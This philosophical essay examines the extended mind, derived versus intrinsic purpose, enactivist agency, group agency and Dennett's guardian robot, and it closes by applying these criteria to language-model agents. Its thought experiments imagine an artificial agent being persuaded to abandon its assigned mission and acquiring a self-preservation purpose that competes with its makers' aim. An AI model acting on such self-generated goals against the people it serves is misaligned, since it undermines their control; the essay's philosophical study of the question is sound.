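Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine how a shape would look if it were rotated, or press a button that rotates it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with the button, including 200 to select it. They also found that players often rotate a shape just to see whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer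 does. If rotating a shape with the implant is part of the player's thinking, it is hard to say why rotating it with the button is not.

Such cases are the basis for what philosophers now call the *parity principle*. It holds that if something in the world contributes to a task in a way we would readily count as thinking had it happened in someone's head, then it is part of that person's thinking.

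### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people do not lose their beliefs whenever they think about something else. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

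Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, as if we explained Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. If beliefs explain where people go, the two men have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

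Without some limits, every library book would be part of everyone's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make the entry a belief:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

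Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Access to the information does not have to be perfect. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, just as Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep. Kim Sterelny also wants the person and the tool to have adapted to each other, and Robert Clowes wants the person to be able to check and revise what the tool contains.

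If the argument succeeds, the notebook is part of Otto's mind. It does not follow that the notebook has a mind or that it acts. The parts of Inga's brain that store addresses are part of her mind too, but Inga is the one who acts. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto is an extended system made up of his body and the notebook, so there is still only one agent.

### The purposes of a part

People can judge a part by how well it serves the purposes of the whole, and its maker may judge it by a different standard. A stationer wants a notebook to take ink well and hold together. The twin's notebook meets that standard but fails to serve his purpose, because he follows it to the wrong street.

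The twin uses his notebook to find his way, so a theory that explains an artefact's function by its use would count the wrong entry as a failure, even if the notebook isn't part of his mind. But on such a theory the notebook is a faulty tool, like an old map. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the twin himself is mistaken, because the entry is one of his beliefs. On their view, nobody has to decide what the notebook is for. Inga never gave her memory a function, and it still matters to her when it fails.

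The purpose of getting to the museum therefore belongs to a system that includes the notebook, but not to the notebook itself. If Otto died and nobody else wanted the notebook, nothing that happened to it could be bad for it.

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with an electronic one that merges similar entries, moves the ones he uses most to the front, and deletes any he has not opened for a year. This is no reason to exclude it from his mind, since human memory also reorganises itself and loses what it does not use. But suppose Otto recorded a penicillin allergy two years ago and has not needed the entry since. The device deletes it, as its maker designed it to do to keep searches fast, and so fails badly by the standard of what Otto needs from a memory.

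The device might also merge the museum's entry with one for a shop on 51st Street and give the museum the shop's address. Clark and Chalmers ask, without answering, whether Otto would believe new information if someone tampered with his notebook. The altered address meets their first three conditions but not the fourth, because Otto never accepted it. The first three are enough to explain why he walks to 51st Street, though the fourth matters more for judging whether he was careless.

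Finally, suppose museums pay the device's maker to put their entries first. Otto trusts the device as he would his own memory, so the maker can influence where he goes without persuading him. A thing can therefore be part of someone's mind without serving that person's purposes. The same problem arises in "midtended" agency, where a language model helps to form its user's intentions. But a device that works against Otto isn't necessarily working for itself. Here, the paid entries benefit the museums and the maker, not the device.

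### The objection from derived content

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, object that the marks in Otto's notebook have the wrong kind of meaning. The figure "53" stands for a number only because people agreed to use it that way, so its content is derived from its users, much as a clock's purpose is. Adams and Aizawa argue that the states of a thinking creature's mind do not get their content from conventions, and that a state must involve some underived content to count as cognitive. They accept that logic and the laws of nature allow thinking to extend beyond the brain, but say nobody has made the case that it now does.

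Andy Clark answered with imaginary Martians whose brains store pictures of the pages they see, so they can later call up a page and read it inwardly. The words on the stored page have derived content, as the words in Otto's notebook do, but we would presumably count the page as part of the Martian's memory. Clark also argued that even if a mind needs some underived content, not every part of it does.

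In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa report that Clark finds their condition both too demanding and too lenient. They reply that they never required every element of a cognitive state to have underived content and see no good reason to. This makes the condition easier to defend but less useful against the Otto case. Otto's desire to see the exhibition has underived content if anything does, and it works together with the notebook entry. They therefore need a further reason to treat the desire and the entry as two states, one mental and one not, rather than as parts of one larger state.

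In *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010), Richard Menary objects that critics of the extended mind have no scientifically respectable theory of what gives a mental state its content. Without one, it is hard to check their claim that brain states have underived content and states of a brain and notebook together do not. That is a serious gap, though those who count Otto's notebook as part of his mind don't have an agreed theory either.

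This dispute matters much less for agency than for the theory of mind. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the notebook is a tool with a derived purpose, but Otto still walks to the museum for his own reasons.

### Does an extended mind make an extended agent?

In *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, Tomczyk (2023) accepts that thinking can extend into artefacts but denies that agency does. She means autonomous agency in the philosophical sense, which makes people responsible for what they do. She argues that an autonomous agent must experience itself as the source of its actions and understand what its beliefs and intentions are about, and that only the human part of an extended system can do this.

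Tomczyk argues that consciousness stays inside the head, using an argument that Chalmers himself published in 2019. According to this argument, conscious information must be directly available to the processes that control the whole system. Information in the notebook has to travel from the page to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the centres of control. Information already in the brain has to travel only part of that last stage. So Otto's memory can include the notebook even though his consciousness does not.

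But the notebook could still be part of the agent. Otto's kidneys have no experience of acting, and they are parts of him. Tomczyk adds that a self is a higher-level property of a physical system and occupies no space, so calling it internal or external makes little sense. If she is right, that counts against extending the self to the notebook, but it seems to count equally against confining the self to the body. Her argument is more convincing as a claim about who decides, since giving Otto a notebook doesn't add anyone who could disagree with him about where to go.

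She also discusses a wheelchair that its user steers by brain signals. Suppose the user intends to turn left, but an error makes the device take control, and it happens to turn left. As with Davidson's climber, the intention and the movement match, yet the user has not acted. Tomczyk explains this with Myles Brand's proposal that an intention must be the immediate cause of an action. Taken literally, that proposal may exclude too much, since a motor always comes between the user's intention and the turning of the wheels. Frankfurt's idea of guidance handles the case better, because after the error the user could no longer stop the turn by changing her mind, as she could with a working chair.

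In another of her cases, Otto commits a crime that he can remember only by reading his notebook. If memory makes him the person he is, and his memory is partly on paper, then Otto without the notebook is arguably someone else, and a court could justly punish only the two together. Tomczyk thinks we would want to punish Otto, because only he experienced committing the crime. She concedes that awkward results like this cannot by themselves refute the idea of an extended agent. A defender could also reply that courts already punish people with artificial legs without considering whether the leg is guilty.

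Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza argue for the extended agent on moral grounds. They describe a necklace with a sensor that makes an annoying sound when its wearer drinks alcohol. If the necklace breaks and she gets drunk, they think it would be unfair to judge her as if she had never relied on it. They regard a device that someone has consciously adopted and fully integrated into her life as part of her, and they want the law to protect it as it does her body. Tomczyk agrees that losing such a device changes what kind of agent a person is and that the law should take this into account, but she maintains that the human being makes the decisions. The two sides could agree on nearly every legal case and differ only over whether "agent" refers to the person alone or to the person together with the tools she uses to decide.

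### Testing the extended system against the enactivist conditions

In a later paper, *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), Tomczyk reaches the opposite verdict because she uses a different concept of agency. She sets aside consciousness and responsibility and applies Barandiaran's three conditions to a person closely coupled with an artefact. She argues that the two form an individual because each continuously affects what the other does next, and that this combined system starts its own activity and pursues something it values. The human supplies the value and the initiative, but Tomczyk thinks it does not matter where in the system they come from.

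The normativity condition is harder to meet than this suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues tie a system's norms to what it needs to keep going, and Otto and his notebook will last equally well if they miss the exhibition. Entries that remind him to eat and take his medicine would be a better example. Otto keeps these entries up to date, and they help keep him alive, so each supports the other as the processes in a cell do. The resemblance is incomplete, because a cell's enzymes break down if the rest of the cell stops replacing them, while the entry about the medicine would still be legible ten years after Otto's death.

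Tomczyk infers that an agent does not have to be alive, since a person and an artefact together are not a living thing. Yet she also says that the living part is what enables the system to meet the conditions. Her example therefore shows that an agent can have non-living parts, but not that it could consist entirely of them.

She ends by suggesting that if anyone ever creates an autonomous artificial system, it will function just like a living organism without being biologically alive. That may be true, but her argument does not establish it, and she explicitly leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment.

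### Why enactivism and the extended mind pull apart

Clark and Chalmers think mental states are defined by their functional role, so on their view Otto's beliefs would stay the same if he copied his notes onto a phone and used it in the same way. Enactivists think mind depends on self-maintenance. They would still ask whether a machine had anything to lose, even if it stored addresses exactly as Inga does and used them to walk to museums.

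Wheeler describes the extended mind as a claim about the physical mechanisms of thinking. In 2010 he argued that enactivists cannot accept it. Maturana and Varela had equated living with cognition, which means that the living system and the cognitive system must have the same boundary. Since life does not extend into notebooks, cognition on this view does not either.

Di Paolo had defended the opposite view a year earlier in *Extended Life*. He argued that the boundary that matters is set by which processes depend on one another, not by a physical barrier such as a skin or membrane. The water boatman, a pond insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs on its abdomen. As it uses up the oxygen in a bubble, more oxygen enters from the water. Di Paolo thinks the bubble is so closely involved in keeping the insect alive that one might call the living system itself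 extended. He also describes cognition as a relation between an organism and its surroundings, in which case it has no location, inside the head or outside it.

This lets enactivists accept some extended systems, but for a different reason from Clark and Chalmers's. The bubble qualifies because it helps the insect maintain itself, whether or not it resembles anything that happens inside the insect. By that standard, the entry about Otto's medicine is a much better candidate than the address of the museum, although Clark and Chalmers would treat them alike.

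If an insect with an air bubble is a new living system, then one creature seems to cease to exist and another to begin whenever the insect dives. Yet enactivists say the air matters because the insect needs it to survive, and that insect is the same one that flew to the pond. It may be simpler to say that the insect depends on the bubble but that the bubble isn't part of it. The choice makes little difference to the question of purposes, because under both descriptions the bubble is good or bad according to whether it helps the insect survive.

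Tomczyk recognises that the two theories conflict but does not think this undermines her test. In her view, the world contains many overlapping autonomous systems, and observers pick out different ones for different purposes. But grouping Otto with his notebook, or the cat with her kitten, does not make either pair self-maintaining.

### Groups

People also create organisations for a use, and the parts of an organisation are already agents. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) asks when a collection of agents is itself an agent by the enactivist conditions.

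A flock of birds probably isn't an agent. In 1987, Craig Reynolds simulated realistic flocks with three rules for each bird: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of your neighbours, and stay near the centre of the group. A flock moves under its own power, and Stapleton and Froese allow that it may even distinguish itself as an individual. But it cannot do better or worse. It exists only as long as the birds follow the rules, and it cannot change how it works to save itself, so it lacks adaptivity.

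An ant colony has a stronger claim. Its members recognise one another by chemical markers, guard its entrances and die defending it. When its food supply or internal temperature changes, the ants change what they do in ways that keep both within safe limits. The colony also produces its own new members. Still, it is less unified than an animal, because it moves to a new nest only when each ant walks there.

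The human body may be too unified for its parts to remain agents. A body cell produces itself much as a bacterium does, but the body can make it destroy itself for the good of the whole. Stapleton and Froese suggest that an ant colony may be the clearest case of an agent made of agents, since both the ants and the colony keep some independence. They treat agency as a matter of degree and warn that making a society more like a single organism would take away much of its members' freedom.

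Close coupling alone does not produce a group agent. Stapleton and Froese describe a simulation of two robots that each had a single artificial neuron. Such a neuron cannot oscillate by itself, because its present activity determines whether that activity will rise or fall, so it can never pass through the same value in both directions. Oscillation needs at least two interacting variables, and chaotic behaviour needs at least three. When the robots interacted, their neurons showed both oscillation and chaos. Explaining either robot's neural activity now required including the other robot, but the pair still had nothing to maintain.

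Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives a functional account of agency, in which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would have things be, and the capacity to act on the two together. Their first example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group also counts as an agent if its procedures give it such states and keep them reasonably consistent.

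This is harder than it sounds, because majority voting can produce contradictions. Suppose three museum trustees agree to lend a painting if and only if it is fit to travel and the borrower is reliable.

| Trustee | Fit to travel? | Borrower reliable? | Lend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the museum's three trustees is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for lending the painting, and a majority rejects the loan. The museum can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and accepting what follows. It will then lend the painting, although two of the trustees think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have attitudes that cannot be inferred from those of its members, and that it is useful to treat such a group as an agent in its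 own right.

They do not require the group to be precarious or to have needs of its own. The museum can be an agent while pursuing exactly what its founder wanted, just as their robot can be an agent even though an engineer chose its task. An enactivist would ask what the museum must do to keep existing, and whether it regulates its dealings with the world accordingly.

Tomczyk thinks some groups pass this stricter test, because their members create and enforce the norms that hold the group together. John Mingers has objected to such views on the grounds that a group does not produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, rather than people, as the parts of a social system, with each communication giving rise to others. Mingers replied that Luhmann does not explain how communications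 arise from what people do.

An institution's need to keep going seems at least able to compete with its founder's purpose. A charity set up to eliminate one disease may succeed and then look for another so that it can keep its staff and donors, even though by the founder's standard it could have closed. If the charity has acquired a purpose of its own, that purpose came largely from the people who work there, who had salaries, friendships and convictions at stake. An artefact with no people inside it would have to acquire such a purpose in some other way.

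## Dennett's guardian robot: whether given purposes can become a machine's own

In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", Daniel Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years. The sleeper's children will be dead long before then, and her more distant descendants may not care what happens to her.

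She could put the capsule in a building with a good supply of water and sunlight, but it could not move if someone wanted to build a motorway through the site. Dennett therefore has her build a giant robot to carry it. The robot must find new sources of energy, notice danger early and move away from it. Nobody will be awake to direct it, so it has to make its own plans. If other people have built similar robots, it will compete with them for fuel, water and lubricants, and it may do better by forming alliances with some of them.

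A move counts as bad if it makes the robot less able to protect the sleeper, because protecting her is the only reason it exists. But she has given up control of the details, so the robot works out smaller goals for itself. Some may take a century, and some will be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one. To manage this, it would have to monitor its own inner states and report on them. Dennett expects that it could hold a conversation about as well as a person.

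### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's essay begins with a much simpler artefact, the coin checker in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain state and accepts it. Some metal slugs produce the same state, and accepting one is an error. The device is for detecting quarters because its designers, owners and users want it to do that. Nothing inside it makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs.

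From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. The device would therefore work in Panama unaltered. Suppose that in one week it accepts 97 quarter-balboas and 3 US quarters. It has made 97 errors if its job is still to detect US quarters, but 3 if its job is now to detect quarter-balboas.

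Dennett thinks the date the standard changes depends on why the device is there. If the owner of the local soft-drink franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one, even if nobody has reset a counter that still shows ten years of quarters. If someone shipped it to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and it gets its new job only when somebody sees that it would be useful. Here he agrees with Millikan that functions depend on what things were selected to do. Where two interpretations are equally well supported, he thinks no further fact makes one of them correct.

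Philosophers object to this account when Dennett applies it to people, though few object to it as an account of vending machines. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and Jones sees one. Dennett's opponents think that he must either wrongly believe it is a horse or rightly believe it is a schmorse, or at least that there is some fact about what he believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the coin device.

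### Searle's distinction

The best known of these opponents is John Searle. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the way a thought or a sentence is about something, so beliefs and hopes have it as well as intentions. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, lists three terms that Searle uses: intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality.

Inga's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the museum whether or not anyone interprets it. A line in a guidebook that gives the same address has derived intentionality, because it is about the museum only through the people who write and read it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Searle as holding that the meaning of language rests on the more basic, intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. When someone says that a river is trying to reach the sea, the intentionality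 is merely as-if, because the river is not trying to do anything.

On this view, the guardian robot's plans are about fuel and danger only in the way a guidebook is about museums, or perhaps only figuratively, as when we say a river is trying to get somewhere. The robot would not really be deciding or wondering, however well it behaved.

Searle's distinction is about meaning, which is not quite the same thing as purpose. The two are connected, because the coin device can make a mistake only if there is something it is supposed to do. But a bacterium could need sugar for its own sake without having any inner state about sugar in Searle's sense. So settling what the robot's thoughts mean would still leave open whether the robot needs anything.

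### The argument from natural selection

Dennett replies that what Searle says about the robot is equally true of the sleeper. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes cannot perceive danger or make plans, so, like the sleeper, they depend on something that can. The resulting argument has four steps:

1. The robot's purposes derive from the sleeper's, because she had it built to serve them.
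2. The sleeper's purposes derive in the same way from natural selection, which shaped people as vehicles for their genes.
3. The sleeper's purposes are nevertheless real, and they are her own.
4. So a purpose can be derived and still be real and belong to whoever has it.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed the claim about survival machines as too radical to take seriously, even though the biology behind it was not controversial. But one can accept the biology and still doubt that selection gives people purposes the way a designer gives them to a robot.

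Step 1 is clearly true on the day the sleeper lies down, but less clearly true two centuries later, when the robot has learned a great deal that she never foresaw. Fred Dretske, whose theory of action Butlin started from, told Dennett that a new artefact could not have original intentionality but might acquire it by learning from its surroundings. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a learning period after which the robot's states have a fixed meaning and can be mistaken, and that nothing marks the end of that period. Dennett added that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do so too. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo's behaviour has a purpose when it rolls the other eggs out of the nest, although it never learned to do this.

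These objections make learning a poor way to distinguish the robot from the sleeper, but they do not show that all the robot's goals still come from her. If another robot persuades it to abandon the capsule, its new goal comes from her only in the sense that she built a robot that could be persuaded.

### Is natural selection like a designer?

*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) challenges step 2 with an argument from the philosophy of biology. Dennett needs selection to help explain why creatures have the traits they have, which the philosopher Elliott Sober denies. Suppose an animal has a daughter with a useful new trait and a son without it. The son dies young, and the daughter passes the trait on to her own daughter. The granddaughter has the trait because a mutation produced it and she inherited it. Her uncle's death didn't affect whether she has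 it. On this view, selection only removes animals and doesn't create traits.

Karen Neander answers that selection can help create traits when it is cumulative, with each generation's changes building on those of the last. Nanay does not try to settle this dispute, but he points out that Dennett's argument depends on one side of it.

Nanay's second objection would apply even if Neander were right. His shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his carefulness. When we call a computer's intentionality derived, we make the stronger claim that what the programmer designed it to do is enough to explain what it is for. So Dennett has to show that what selection favoured in the past is enough to explain what a particular heart or mind is for today.

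That works only if today's heart is the same kind of thing as the hearts that selection favoured, and Nanay argues that there is no good way to say what makes it so. If a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular. Shape can't define a heart, because fish and crocodiles have differently built hearts and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent from the same genes can't define it either, since an eagle's wing would then be the same kind of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. One could count only recent ancestors, but how recent they have to be depends on when the function changed, so the explanation would again rely on function.

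Dennett can answer part of this, because he doesn't think designers settle functions either. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. If the maker's intention doesn't decide what that object is for, selection doesn't have to settle functions to be comparable to a designer. But this doesn't affect Nanay's point about the shirt, that an outside cause is not enough to make something derived in the way a computer's function is.

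Another, simpler difference is that the sleeper wanted something from the robot, whereas natural selection wants nothing from the sleeper. Dennett himself says that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and that genes could not be more stupid. He does think selection can favour a trait for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because they beat rhythmically. That may be enough to make it true that hearts are for pumping, but it doesn't give the sleeper an aim to serve. A robot that abandons her capsule lets her down, but she lets no one down if she decides not to have children.

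### Purposes for machines, or for nobody?

Dennett accepts step 3 only in part. He will call human intentionality real, but he denies that it is intrinsic. In his view, a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about milk than one on paper, because the meaning of either depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes. If anything has original intentionality, he thinks, it is natural selection, which has no thoughts.

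The argument, then, is supposed to show that nobody has purposes of their own in Searle's sense of "intrinsic", not that the robot does. Searle could respond that if the argument implies that Inga's belief is about the museum only in the way that her guidebook is, one of its premises must be false. Nanay gives him a reason to suspect the second premise, but says explicitly that this would not show that computers cannot think.

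"Own" also has an ordinary sense, in which people can learn to ignore the interests of their genes and decide for themselves what matters most. Dennett agrees that they can. In that sense, the sleeper's wish to see the 25th century is her own, wherever it came from, and having a maker does not by itself prevent the robot from having purposes of its own.

But this only removes an objection to the robot's having purposes of its own, without giving a reason to think it has them. The coin device also has a derived purpose, and nobody concludes that it has any stake in catching slugs. Dennett can point out that the guardian is far more flexible and can reflect on what it is doing. Those abilities are a strong reason to say that it acts, and the guardian would easily pass the causal test that the thermostat failed. Yet a more resourceful guardian might just be better at keeping the sleeper alive,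 without her survival mattering any more to it.

### Three senses of "derived"

Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "derived" for three different relations. A purpose may be derived in its *origin*, meaning that something outside the system explains how the system came to have it. It may *depend on others' aims*, so that it would change or lapse if those people wanted something else. Or it may exist only by *attribution*, as part of how an observer describes the system.

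| Purpose | Outside origin? | Still depends on others' aims? | Only in the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin device accepts quarters | Yes | Yes | No |
| The guardian keeps the sleeper alive | Yes | Yes, when it is new | No |
| The kitten keeps warm | Yes | No | No |
| The river reaches the sea | There is no purpose to explain | No | Yes |

Step 1 of Dennett's argument is most plausible as a claim about dependence. If the sleeper woke in 2200 and decided to stay awake, keeping her in hibernation would no longer be a success. Step 2 is true only as a claim about origin. If selection began to favour people who disliked music, music would not become bad for the sleeper. So the meaning changes between the two steps, despite the words "in the same way" in step 2. Her case shows that a purpose can be one's own even if it has an outside origin, but not that it can be one's own while it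 still depends on what somebody else wants.

Dennett would resist this, because he thinks a person's states could change their meaning without any change inside her, as the coin device's state did when the device was moved to Panama. He may be right about thoughts, and the case of Jones and the schmorse gives his view some support. His view is less plausible for needs. A kitten taken to Panama would be cold less often, but cold would still affect it in the same way.

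Other arguments also conflate the senses. Popa starts from the goal's origin, that people set it, and concludes that it remains theirs. Searle's as-if intentionality is a matter of attribution, so someone who says that a machine's goals are "only derived" may mean either that they belong to its users or that it has none. The coin device shows how these claims differ, because whether it has accepted the wrong coin depends entirely on its owner and not on a passing observer.

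In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi states the distinction between origin and dependence more formally, as a distinction between causal and constitutive dependence. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people find useful. A car that popped into existence in a world where nobody had any use for it would have the same capacities but no function. In her view, an artefact's purposes are derivative because they depend on people having a use for it, not because people manufactured it.

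### A guardian that repairs itself

Enactivists agree with Dennett that a purpose can be a system's own even if it came from outside, but their test is whether the system now depends on its own activity to keep going.

Dennett's robot finds fuel and avoids danger, but that would not be enough, just as needing a charger was not. The four centuries make a difference, however, because its parts will wear out. If each part lasts about 20 years and there are no mechanics, the robot will have to replace each one roughly twenty times by 2401. It needs arms to dig up ore and a workshop to turn the ore into parts. The arms depend on the workshop for new joints, and the workshop depends on the arms for ore and repairs. If either stopped for good, the other would soon stop too, and after a few decades the robot around the capsule would have broken down completely.

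This is much closer to the precariousness of a cell. If the robot also notices when its stock of parts is falling and moves to where parts are more plentiful before it runs out, it regulates its exchanges with the world to keep existing, as a hungry bacterium does.

Now suppose that the capsule fails after 150 years and the sleeper dies. The robot can no longer succeed at keeping her alive. If it were indestructible, nothing could now go wrong for it. But the robot that has to rebuild itself still needs ore, and a flood that buried the ore would be bad for it even though nobody was left who cared. So it has a purpose that no longer depends on the sleeper, even if she designed the workshop.

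But that purpose is to keep itself going, and she built the robot to protect her. While she is alive, the two purposes can conflict, as self-repair and finding lights could for the light-seeking robot. One winter there might be only enough power to run either the capsule's refrigerator or the workshop. Learning to rebuild itself has given the robot a second purpose, but it hasn't made protecting her a purpose of the robot's own.

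Could keeping the sleeper alive become the robot's own purpose as well? Suppose that heat from the refrigerator keeps the robot's joints from freezing in winter. Looking after the capsule would then be part of how the robot survived. But the robot would need only a working refrigerator, which would keep its joints just as warm if the capsule were empty. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, the sleeper's survival might come closer to mattering to the robot, because after three centuries most of its habits might be organised around her and might break down without her. But this faces the same doubt about whether the loss of a machine's habits is bad for anyone.

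Moosavi raises a more general problem for any attempt to base a thing's good on a causal loop. In an example from Mark Bedau, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and is pinned there by backwash that the stick itself helps to create, but being pinned is not good for the stick. Justin Garson's example is panic disorder. An attack makes a person more alert to her bodily sensations, which makes another attack more likely, and she avoids the places where she might have learned that the sensations were harmless. The disorder maintains itself through several such mechanisms, but doctors do not regard them as functions.

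The stick is the easier case, because it does nothing to stay pinned when the current changes. Panic disorder is more like the nail-biting habit, which persists even though it harms the person. It seems wrong to say that the disorder itself has a good, because it is part of a patient whom it harms. The guardian isn't part of a larger creature in that way. But Moosavi is right that describing the loop doesn't by itself show that continuing is good for the guardian. One also has to assume that a system of this kind can do well or badly. Enactivists assume this about bacteria, and anyone who agrees with them needs a reason not to assume it about something made of metal.

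### Do toasters have interests?

Some environmental philosophers face a version of this problem when they try to show that trees have a *good of their own*, or interests, meaning that things can be good or bad for a tree regardless of what anyone else wants. A tree does not have to take an interest in anything for this to be true. For example, acid rain can be bad for a maple even though the maple cannot care about it.

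John Basl and Ronald Sandler base a thing's own good on selection. Flowers make nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to earlier flowers, so making it has an end, and what helps a plant achieve its ends is good for the plant. But people also select the parts of artefacts. A toaster has a spring because springs lift the toast, so by the same reasoning the toaster has a good of its own. Basl and Sandler accept this conclusion in *The good of non-sentient entities* as the best solution to a puzzle about synthetic organisms, which are both organisms and artefacts. Basl writes in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that synthetic organisms force philosophers to reconsider whether organisms and artefacts are fundamentally different.

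They look for a difference that would include the maple but not the toaster, and they reject each candidate. The difference cannot be that people make artefacts to use them, because people bred some dogs to catch rats, and breaking a leg is still bad for such a dog. It also cannot be that other people's intentions explain an artefact's ends, because parents might shape a child, genetically and through her upbringing, to want to be a musician, and the ambition would still be hers.

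Both examples show that an outside origin doesn't matter, but they don't show the same about dependence on others' aims, since the broken leg would be bad for the dog even if nobody wanted any rats caught. Basl and Sandler also consider whether something must maintain itself to have a good, and reply that computers do so by adjusting their fans and removing viruses. But a computer doesn't rebuild the parts it needs to keep existing, whereas the maple and the self-repairing guardian do. Basl and Sandler object that requiring metabolism would beg the question in favour of living things. Requiring precariousness avoids this objection, because the guardian could be precarious without being alive.

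Their conclusion can therefore be read as a reason to give up the premise that leads to it, and many critics read it that way. Moosavi explains that the premise is wrong because a thing can have an end without benefiting from achieving it. Eyes are for seeing, but the person, not the eyes, benefits from sight. If the inference from ends to interests fails for eyes, we have no reason to trust it for toasters, whose ends serve the people who want toast.

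Moosavi proposes that when we say something has a function, we already assume that something benefits. Some functions of a tree's roots serve nobody outside the tree, so the tree itself must benefit. A Merino sheep has purposes of both kinds: its long wool is for making cloth, and its heart is for keeping the sheep alive. Moosavi admits that her proposal relies on a controversial theory, which makes a good outcome part of what a function is. Someone who doubts that trees can benefit might reject that theory. But asking who benefits does not depend on the theory, and is enough to undermine the case for the toaster.

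Basl holds that having a good of its own does not make a thing matter morally, so even someone who accepts that toasters have interests need not worry about how to treat them. In a later book, which Moosavi discusses, he imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down or destroy the artefacts she has left, and he thinks she has no duty to spare them. He concludes that interests based only on ends generally do not matter morally, and he accepts that this applies to plants too. Moosavi replies that the thought experiment cannot support this conclusion, because the woman would also have no duty to her artefacts if they had no interests.

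The sleeper might face a similar choice when she leaves the capsule in 2401 and no longer needs the robot. If the robot rebuilds itself, dismantling it will harm it in a way that scrapping a toaster doesn't harm the toaster. But that alone gives her no more reason to spare it than a doctor has to spare bacteria. She would have a stronger reason if the robot could suffer or care about its own future, but its ability to replace its own joints doesn't show that it can do either.

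## Language-model agents: the criteria applied to present systems

Some present systems have several of the abilities that Dennett gave his guardian robot. They converse fluently, make plans and work for hours without anyone directing each step, but unlike the robot, none has to dig up ore to repair itself. Whether they count as agents depends partly on which system we mean, because people use "AI agent" for at least three things.

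The simplest case is a trained language model answering a single prompt. The model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Answering a prompt doesn't change the numbers inside the model, which were fixed in training, so the text is the only trace left when the answer ends. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

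Engineers can also run the model in a loop. Suppose the owner of an online shop writes, "Some customers can't check out. Please find the fault and fix it." A surrounding program sends the model her message and a list of tools, such as commands for reading files and running tests. The model might output a plan followed by a command to open the error log. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It may also save notes for the next day and prompt the model to check its own work. The loop can continue without further input from the owner until the checkout works.

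Finally, many such loops can work together by exchanging messages. One might divide the shop's problem into parts, another might write the repair, and a third might check the repair for mistakes.

### The three conditions applied

Barandiaran was the lead author of the enactivist definition of agency. In a 2025 journal article, he and Almendros apply the definition's three conditions to systems like ChatGPT and conclude that language models fail individuality and normativity, and partly fail interactional asymmetry.

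A language model does not mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as individuality requires. People build, store and run it, and nothing it writes helps keep it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say whether the system is the text passing through the calculation, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

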